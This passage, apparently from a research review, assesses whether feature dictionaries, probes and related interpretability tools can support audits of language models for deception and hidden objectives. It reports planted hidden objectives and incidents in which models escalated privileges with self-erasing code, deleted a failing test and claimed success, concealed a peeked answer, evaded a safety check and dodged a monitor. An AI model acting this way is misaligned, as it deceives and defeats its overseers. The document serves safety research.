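Only one dictionary had labels, and its most informative entries were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. An order to buy shares would involve most of these whether or not it was legal. DeLeeuw and colleagues also chose the entries because they differed between the groups, so a plot of those differences is weak evidence that the entries would detect dishonesty in another setting.

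### Comparisons with probes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so we might expect it to do better on text like those examples and a dictionary to do better on unfamiliar text. Smith and colleagues tested this on harmful intent in users' requests. They trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, some reworded to get round the model's safeguards. The final test used different datasets and kinds of rewording, and included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

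The measure of success was the chance that a detector scores a harmful request higher than a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An ordinary probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B scored above 0.999, even on unfamiliar requests. The best single dictionary entry did much worse and could not properly separate even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 entries fitted the training examples but did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones.

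The researchers had expected the dictionary to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a few meaningful entries should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. To see whether the dictionary had lacked the relevant concepts, they trained it further on chat data, but this closed only about half of the gap. They also trained a probe on the rebuilt activations. It scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests than a probe on the original activations, while on familiar requests the difference was about 0.002. The dictionary had thus lost information that mattered mainly in new situations, where auditors most need it.

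Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and think a mixture of them is likely. Even in a perfect dictionary, harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The model might have simple concepts for it that the dictionary left out or failed to learn cleanly. The dictionary might also represent accidental patterns as well as it represents the real ones, so a probe that uses a few entries would be no more likely to rely on the real ones.

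The dictionary did help the researchers find a mistake in their data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

A single task might have understated how useful dictionaries are, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared a set of five standard kinds of probe with a larger set that also included probes built from dictionary entries. For each task, they chose the method from each set that did best on validation examples, then tested it on new ones.

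With plenty of balanced examples, the second researcher, who had the dictionary, chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples or making one answer much rarer than the other, but neither change gave the second researcher a meaningful advantage on average. In separate comparisons, an ordinary probe also did better than a dictionary probe when they mislabeled some training examples or tested on a different kind of text.

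Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in a few case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet. They took the same few examples they had used to find dictionary entries and built directions by subtracting the activations for unrelated texts from those for relevant ones. They could not interpret any of the directions, and most did not steer the model as intended. This suggests that dictionaries may be better when researchers have only a handful of examples and want to understand or steer a concept. The larger study found that dictionaries had no such advantage for detection.

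In a forum thread about that study, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, one participant defends dictionaries. They argue that the comparison with probes matters little if people only want to discover features they did not know to look for, and that dictionaries may capture the model's own concepts rather than the ones that interest us. This is a fair defence of dictionaries as a research tool, but it does not much help auditors, who need to find the concepts that interest them, above all deception.

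Probes alone are not enough to judge whether a model is deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers in realistic scenarios, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a model deceived in one conversation in 10,000, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive conversations in a million. It would also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so about 99% of the alarms would be false. Auditors could reduce the false alarms by examining the flagged conversations more closely, but the probe would still miss some deception, so it could not show that there was none.

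### Comparisons of steering

If a feature's label describes what the feature does, turning the feature up should add the labelled concept to the model's answers. *AxBench* (2025) tests this by turning up features while the model responds to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

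Steering with sparse autoencoder features did poorly in this test. Simple alternatives did better, and telling the model in the prompt to include the concept did best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the labels caused much of the failure. They took posts from question-and-answer websites on subjects such as sport, cooking and law, where users had tagged each post with its topics. They labelled an entry with a tag if it fired throughout posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. They also separately measured how much an entry affects the model's output, and kept only the 50 best matches.

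Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each entry, whereas the original study used one strength for all of them. With these changes, steering in Gemma 2 9B came close to the results of LoRA, which adjusts the model by training a small number of extra weights, at least for several of the websites. Steering still did worse than prompting, but most of the gap disappeared when the test was simply whether the output included the concept, which depends most directly on the label. In contrast, 100 randomly chosen entries with their published labels did about as badly as in the original test.

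Jørgensen and Hansen's study is the best recent evidence that some entries do what their labels suggest, and it is also evidence that many published labels are poor. It is weaker evidence on whether auditors could label a whole catalogue, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches for topics that many people had written about. Their method also needs examples that people have already tagged. To apply it to deception, auditors would need examples of models deceiving people, which they would also need to train a probe.

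### Entries that matter while silent

About 99% of entries are inactive on any given prompt, and anyone who reads only the active ones assumes that the others do not matter. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found that inactive entries can matter for refusals.

An entry can be inactive because its concept is hardly present or because other entries suppress it. Suppose an entry activates only if its total input is above 2. On one prompt, the concept is hardly present and the text supplies an input of 1, so the entry stays inactive. On another, the concept is strongly present and the text supplies 5, but other active entries subtract 4. The total is again 1, so a list of active entries would omit this entry for both prompts.

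Swain and Dutta studied transcoder entries in five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found individual entries that the models relied on when refusing harmful requests, since switching one off could turn a refusal into a harmful answer. When a reworded version of the same request succeeded, these entries fired less strongly and the inputs that suppressed them were stronger. When Swain and Dutta strengthened those inputs without changing the request, the models complied more often.

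The switching-off experiment used refusals in which the entry was active, so it shows what can happen when an important entry becomes inactive. The measurements on reworded requests show that this also happens without the researchers' intervention. Together, these results suggest that harmful behaviour may sometimes occur because an entry failed to activate, in which case there may be no worrying label among the active entries.

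The same could apply to deception. A model might have a feature that corrects misleading statements, and the model might mislead a user when something suppresses that feature. Swain and Dutta did not test this, but auditors would have to consider it before concluding that a model is honest because its deception features are inactive.

### From entries to conduct

A lie also depends on the relation between what the speaker believes and says. In the game of snails and slugs, suppose a dictionary has one entry that fires when the model's role is Snail and another that fires when it is about to say it is a Snail. Both labels are correct and neither sounds dangerous.

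| Role entry | Statement entry | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | Honest |
| Fires | Silent | Lie |
| Silent | Fires | Lie |
| Silent | Silent | Honest |

If the four cases are equally common, each entry fires in half of the lies and half of the honest answers, so neither alone helps the auditor detect a lie. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the two entries also fails, whatever the weights. With weights *a* and *b*, the lies score *a* and *b*, while the honest answers score 0 and *a* + *b*. Both pairs have the same total, so the two lies cannot both score above a threshold while the two honest answers score below it. To recognise a lie, the auditor has to check whether exactly one of the entries fires.

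A model may represent the mismatch between what it says and what it believes in a separate direction, so a dictionary could contain a feature for lying. Probes have had success in detecting deceptive answers, which suggests that activations contain such a direction, or at least something that usually accompanied deception in those tests. But the model may not represent the mismatch separately every time it lies.

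The same applies to longer plans. A model could hide a failed test using only features for summarising results, keeping a report short and reassuring a worried client. Those features would also be active in thousands of honest reports.

A goal may also have no entry in the feature list if the model represents it only tacitly, as a disposition spread over many habits. The experiments with real models do not show that this happens. The inactive deception features in *The Secret Agenda* could equally result from bad labels or an incomplete dictionary.

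### What a claim about circuits would have to show

Defenders of enumerative safety can reply that Elhage and colleagues made a claim about circuits, not about what a list of labels can show on its own. Templeton and colleagues likewise say that a satisfactory analysis of their safety-relevant features would probably require understanding the circuits they belong to. This reply largely answers the objection that harmless features can combine into a deceptive plan, since a circuit describes how features combine.

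The test that Elhage and colleagues proposed asks whether a deception feature takes part in a circuit that chooses the model's statements. It still depends on correct labels, because auditors have to know which features concern deception. A well-behaved model could also fail it. The harm feature in Claude 3 Sonnet took part in a refusal, and a deception feature could likewise help a model warn a user about fraud. Auditors would have to show something more specific, such as that deception features never make the model more likely to state something it represents as false.

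They would also have to limit the combined effect of many weak influences. Suppose the odds that a model gives a false answer are 1 to 20, and each of 300 active entries raises the natural logarithm of those odds by 0.01. Each entry alone changes the odds by only about 1%, so an auditor might reasonably ignore it. Together they add 3 to the logarithm, which multiplies the odds by about 20 and makes a false answer about as likely as a true one. Templeton and colleagues were increasingly concerned about a related problem, that small accidental weights between features might make circuits hard to understand.

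The analysis would also have to include inactive features. An attribution graph shows the features that were active on one prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out features whose inactivity may explain the answer. To make a claim about every prompt, auditors would need to know which features normally prevent a false statement and what could suppress them.

Templeton and colleagues said they would like to be able to make narrower claims, for example that suppressing or activating particular entries gives high assurance that the model will not provide helpful advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Even this would require evidence that the model could not produce the advice through other entries. But auditors could say in advance what counts as such advice, which is much harder for deception.

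For honesty, the corresponding claim might be that the model's statements depend on what it represents as true. In the game, researchers could test this by changing the activations that represent the model's role from Snail to Slug and checking whether its answer changes. A successful test would be good evidence, but only about one circuit and one kind of fact. To conclude that the model is aligned, auditors would need the same result for everything the model might tell someone, including subjects where they do not know what it represents as true.

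## What feature catalogues have contributed to audits

Researchers can measure how much a feature dictionary helps auditors by planting a fault in a model, keeping it secret and seeing which auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with four human teams as the auditors.

### A planted objective

The fault came from how developers train chatbots. They often use a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers roughly as a human judge would, and train the chatbot to get high scores. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this and to hide it.

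*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained in two stages. First, the model read invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

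An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom. To succeed, they must discover that the model adds chocolate because it has learned that reward models rate it highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. People who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test, so Trenton Bricken and others (2025) replaced them with AI agents. The agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents.

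Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the dictionary may therefore have worked as a complicated search engine for the incriminating documents, which an auditor with the training data could search directly. In their own version of the test, agents that could search only the model's first-stage training text often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the invented paper almost at once. They also worry that dictionaries may learn only concepts that their training text mentions often and directly, and miss one that the model has pieced together from many documents. A real model might well develop a hidden aim in that way, since nobody would have written a paper about it.

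### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A test with one planted objective provides little evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They also used two ways of training the model not to confess, so each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of methods.

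The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the test model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
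|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools prompt the model in unusual ways, and none of them uses its internals. A helper model writes many varied prompts and collects the results. Without the helper, the techniques did no better than ordinary chat, mostly because the agent used them too rarely or too unimaginatively.

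The dictionary tool used a published sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues recorded the test model's activations on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active entries on each token. A language model then discarded tokens whose active entries had no common theme, which the researchers took to be noise. They found that the dictionary gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

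The dictionary did help in one case. Some test models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the dictionary. The active entries included some for AI governance and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model revealed its bias. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes each.

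In another case, the agent failed to follow up a good clue from the dictionary. The test model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. Entries for the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for this kind of cheating. A better auditor might have done so, and the researchers expect the difference between tools to narrow somewhat as agents improve.

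One model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic, and no tool that used the model's internals helped in auditing it. This is probably due to a weakness in how the researchers chose the prompts. If nothing in the 50 prompts suggests that the user works at Anthropic, a dictionary entry connected with the favouritism is unlikely to fire. The published dictionary was also trained before the behaviours were planted, so it would have no entry for any new feature that the planting created.

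The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the test models. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on the hardest type. If an auditor thought a model was 10% likely to have a fault, and a search had a 22.2% chance of finding any fault that existed, an unsuccessful search would lower the auditor's estimate only to about 8%.

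Even that figure may overstate the auditors' ability. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that brief training on a narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. Every test model also had a fault to find, and the agent had to make ten guesses regardless of what it saw. The benchmark therefore measures how often an auditor finds an existing fault, but not how often it would correctly clear a model without one.

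### The entries behind emergent misalignment

Dictionaries have done better when researchers could compare two versions of the same model. Betley and others had found that OpenAI's GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it on code with security flaws, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. One model, fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

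Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 2.1 million entries on the middle layer of GPT-4o. Before and after fine-tuning the model, they asked it 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and they kept the 1,000 entries whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these and narrowed the list to the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

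The most powerful entry, which the researchers called "toxic persona", fired on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by asking it to play a role. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The rise in this entry's activation alone separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

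This is the best evidence so far that a dictionary can expose the cause of bad behaviour. However, the auditors did not find the entries by searching the labels for danger. Such a search would probably have missed most of them, because the other nine had labels such as "sarcastic advice", "understatement", "scathing review" and "first person narrative". No single entry represented misalignment in general. Turning up the toxic persona entry produced more recommendations to break the law but not more false statements, while turning up an entry for satire did produce false statements.

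Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits these labels. A model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including nasty and mocking ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these characters because they make bad advice more likely, so the model also shows more of their other behaviour.

Their method depended on knowing the bad behaviour in advance, because they chose questions that elicited it and then measured it while steering. To see how much this mattered, they ranked the entries again using only the text on which they had fine-tuned the models. The toxic persona entry and three entries for sarcasm were still among the top 100. An auditor could read 100 labels in an afternoon, but would have to recognise sarcasm as a warning sign. The auditor also could not test the entries by steering without knowing which behaviour to measure.

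*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a manual classification of the 200 features that changed most after fine-tuning. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned conversation structure, particular tokens or prompt layout. Features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions became more active in every model. Features for refusing requests, responding to a crisis and empathetic language became less active, so an auditor who looked only at increases would have missed part of the change.

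Wang and colleagues also found warning signs before misaligned behaviour appeared. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad code or bad health advice, the toxic persona entry was already substantially more active, although the models scored 0% on a behavioural test for misalignment. Misalignment appeared on that test at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A separate model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0%, but the entry was more active in it, and it was more deceptive on other tests.

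Other methods also found signs of a misaligned persona. Some of the misaligned models occasionally mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, which can be read without a feature dictionary. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in their activations, and describes how to extract a persona direction before any model has become misaligned. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with the dictionary than with simpler methods. They also call their audit relatively straightforward, since the behaviour was already known and easy to reproduce, and the fine-tuning was brief.

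### Incidents in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has used a feature dictionary on a commercial model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which nobody had planted anything. The company released the model only to selected partners, mainly for defending software against attack. According to the model's public safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

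The researchers began with a list of concepts chosen in advance instead of going through the dictionary entry by entry. The concepts included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested and *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by cheating. For each concept, an automated process wrote contrasting examples and used them to find matching entries. The researchers also added some entries they had noticed while studying transcripts from other investigations.

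The main advantage of a dictionary is the chance of finding something unforeseen. Researchers lose most of that advantage when they choose concepts in advance, as they do for a probe. The entries added from transcripts recover some of it, but only for situations that had already attracted someone's attention.

During training, the researchers regularly sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of each chosen entry. They flagged a transcript if any entry reached a level that only 1% of a reference set had reached. With many entries, this flags many transcripts. If 50 entries each independently flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag. A Claude-based process therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying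 of the remaining transcripts.

In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria that would decide its score, which it eventually found. In another, features for snooping and for bypassing security were active as the model used an application menu to run commands it had no proper tool for. In a third, a feature for guilt was active when the model emptied some files it could not delete because a bug had removed the deletion tool. The researchers worried that rewarding this solution might teach the model to ignore restrictions.

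Anthropic also used the dictionary to examine misconduct found during internal use. An early version of the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to change, and it found a way to inject code that would run with greater privileges. The code then erased itself. Entries for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as the model wrote and ran the code, although the model had added a comment giving a plausible reason for the erasure, which was to keep later file comparisons clean.

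In another incident, the model ran an overly broad search and saw an answer it had been told not to read. It submitted the answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Its written reasoning already revealed this motive. The feature dictionary was more useful for judging whether the model had meant to find the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so the researchers concluded that it had probably seen the answer by accident.

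Anthropic takes the active entries as a sign that the model knew its actions were deceptive. This is reasonable but not certain, because an entry for concealment might fire on any code that deletes its own traces, whatever the purpose. In a third incident, the model tried to work around a safety check that had blocked it. In Anthropic's reading, the entries for secrecy and policy violation tracked this evasion but did not show that the model thought evading the check was wrong.

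Steering experiments unexpectedly showed that a feature's effect on behaviour can depend on how strongly it is steered, which matters for any claim about circuits. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials, and the researchers expected a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" to be involved. Turning the feature down stopped the search because the model no longer considered the idea. Turning it up strongly also stopped the search, because the model recognised the danger and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely and a larger one made it less likely. An auditor who tested the feature at only one strength could reach the wrong conclusion about whether it promotes bad behaviour.

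The researchers also found that the effects of individual entries often changed during training. Most of these analyses used early versions of the model, so even if auditors had correctly worked out what every entry did in one version, they would have had to check again for the version Anthropic released.

### Activations turned into text

A training transcript exposed a gap in the Mythos dictionary. The model was asked to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. An entry for knowingly breaking rules was active, but the researchers found no entry for awareness of being graded. A different tool suggested that, on about 10% of the tokens, the model was thinking about how a grader would react. Anthropic trusts the other tool here and suspects that the dictionary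 may have been too small to learn the relevant entry.

The other tool is part of a *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described in May 2026. It rebuilds an activation vector from a written description instead of a few active entries. One language model, the *verbalizer*, turns the activation vector *h* into a text *z* of a few paragraphs. A second, the *reconstructor*, produces a vector ĥ from the text alone. Training adjusts both models to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small on average.

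This goal doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the researchers started both models as copies of the model under study and first trained them on summaries in which Claude had guessed what a language model would be processing at the end of a passage. At that stage the rebuilt activations explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor still worked nearly as well, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

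The announcement *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and similar tools "don't speak for themselves". An auditor has to work out what each feature means and then what a few hundred of them mean together. A natural language autoencoder's written description does both in one step and is not limited to a fixed set of concepts.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the verbalizer's descriptions helped its researchers explain why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was probably a native Russian speaker, long before anything in the question suggested it. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English without their answers.

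The descriptions also contain errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a substantial share of the specific claims about the input text are false, and that further training did not reduce this share. For a passage about the history of Korea, a description might name a king or a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often right, as were claims that recurred on several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check only claims about the text. Auditors want to know whether claims about the model, such as "the model suspects a test", are true, and these cannot be checked against a passage.

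Descriptions that suggest a model suspects a test have been checked indirectly. If they track the model's suspicion, they should mention tests more often on artificial questions than in real use, and less often when the questions are rewritten to look natural. The descriptions mostly followed this pattern. In 10 of 16 collections of test questions, they showed signs of suspicion in more than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned any suspicion itself. On one test, which gives the model a chance to commit blackmail, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own words. The measure is therefore useful for comparisons but does not give the true rate of suspicion.

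The researchers then repeated the audit of the model with the planted objective, giving AI agents different combinations of tools. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text that excluded the invented Oxford documents. Agents with the natural language autoencoder's written descriptions sometimes found the objective without access to the training data. Agents with the sparse autoencoder gained no reliable advantage. Its entries covered individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of exploiting reward models.

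This comparison somewhat favours the newer tool, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, which had been trained on the invented documents. The researchers say they would also start from a copy when auditing a commercial model, so the advantage is realistic. The results also depended on which layer the natural language autoencoder was trained on. Explanations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not the exploitation of reward models, which appeared only in explanations from a layer near the middle.

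Dictionaries are still useful alongside this tool. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about 5 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical beyond roughly that length, whereas sparse autoencoders and probes might be run over a whole training process. Dictionary entries can also be used to check the verbalizer's descriptions. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator that gave 492 and reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph showed that an entry for numbers ending in 91 had been active before the calculator ran.

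Using a natural language autoencoder, however, moves away from the original goal of enumerative safety, because it has no list of items to check. It describes one activation at a time, so auditors learn about the inputs they try but nothing definite about other inputs, as with behavioural tests.

### What the internal evidence counted for

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It said the model was the best aligned it had released but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because people would give such a capable model harder tasks and supervise it less.

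The dictionary was one of many sources of evidence, along with automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, monitoring of internal use and tests by outside organisations. Anthropic does not argue in the system card that the model is safe because its dictionary contains no dangerous entries, or because the dangerous ones take no part in certain circuits. The internal evidence mainly helped to interpret incidents and to estimate how often the model suspected it was being tested.

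That estimate came not from the dictionary but from the written descriptions, which contained signs in about 29% of the test conversations that the model suspected a test without saying so. Anthropic judged this rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to conclude that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations. When researchers suppressed an early version's directions for suspecting a test, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped more with harmful requests.

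To argue against the possibility that the model was hiding a consistent bad aim, Anthropic relied largely on the model's limited abilities. In one set of tests, the model had instructions to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, and it succeeded in only about 4% to 5% of attempts. In another, it often gave away a secret password during a long conversation. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model could not have concealed such an aim throughout the assessment. This argument gets weaker as models improve, which is when a complete list of features would be most valuable.

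Anthropic had also reviewed an early version for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model widely in tools that can act on the company's computers. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks, found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour, including the attempts to cover up wrongdoing, only afterwards, by monitoring internal use.

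## Other ways to a complete account

Sparse autoencoders are only one way to look for a complete account of a model, so their failures do not settle whether such an account is possible. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues described three ways to undo superposition. Researchers could train a model that has none, find the feature directions of an ordinary model after training, as sparse autoencoders try to do, or train a model with less superposition and then decode what is left.

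The first way is easy in a toy model. A penalty on the activations makes the network drop its less important features, and the superposition disappears, but the loss rises. Elhage and colleagues expected the loss to rise a lot in a language model, because superposition lets a network act like a much bigger one. The increase might be smaller in a mixture of experts, which need not run the neurons for German on French text. Developers could then add many more neurons without using more compute, and give each feature its own neuron.

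The argument for the combined approach is that training should leave a model with roughly the amount of superposition that minimises its loss, and a curve is almost flat near its minimum. If the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best amount, cutting superposition by 10% raises the loss only 1% as much as removing it all. Developers could therefore make models slightly easier to decode with almost no increase in loss, but later reductions would raise it much more.

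Elhage and colleagues hoped it might be possible to eliminate superposition completely, because their toy models switched abruptly between having it and not having it. They also thought that even a weak model without superposition would be valuable for research, because it would provide a known list of features to test other methods against.

### The case for the ambitious goal

Leo Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field should keep trying to understand networks fully. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote the post in a personal capacity. He thinks looking inside a model helps most when several explanations fit its behaviour equally well, such as when it may be scheming (pretending to share its developers' aims). He compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper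 debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

His other main argument is that future systems will probably differ a great deal from present ones, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress without an exact definition of full understanding. They can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and see how much performance drops. They can also swap out everything a circuit supposedly does not need. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and tighten them over time. Gao treats the zero scores as room for improvement, but they also show how far the field is from labels an auditor could rely on.

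One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail in an AI system. Gao might settle for an account that lets a person answer any one question about the system, given enough time. But confirming the answer would still require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model made it wrong, which takes the same detail. The commenter thought that if Gao accepted good but inconclusive arguments, his goal would differ little from the pragmatic view.

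This objection applies directly to enumerative safety, because a complete list of features was meant to support the claim that there is "no hidden structure anywhere." Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but defends pursuing it as a bet that would bring large benefits if it succeeded. Another commenter argued for the attempt on the grounds that training a model against signals from simpler tools encourages it to hide those signals, while a deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

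### Training with very few connections

Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition in 2023, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections between neurons in a transformer, the standard design for language models, by making most of its weights exactly zero. If a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, training has fewer ways to spread a concept across many neurons.

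The team started training with all the weights available. After each training step, it kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero, keeping fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team also limited activations so that about one in four was nonzero. It trained all the models on Python code.

To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or *circuit*, that could still do it. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value so that it carried no information about the input. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (*dense*) models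 with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the model, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so the researchers were optimistic that someone could have understood it without knowing the task.

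A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

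Auditors want explanations like this one, which predicted a failure on inputs outside the original test. But the researchers chose these circuits partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. The core of the bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task, which an auditor looking for an unknown danger would not have.

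Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether people could understand a weight-sparse transformer without choosing a task first. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, switching the weight back on only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and switching it on everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

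About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's model reliably passed, as did about 10% of those from another sparse model. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. A rule about when a weight matters also does not explain what the weight does.

The biggest limitation is compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say it will be infeasible to train a leading model this way, though they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. The 2026 tests of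 individual weights still used the 2025 model and others of modest size.

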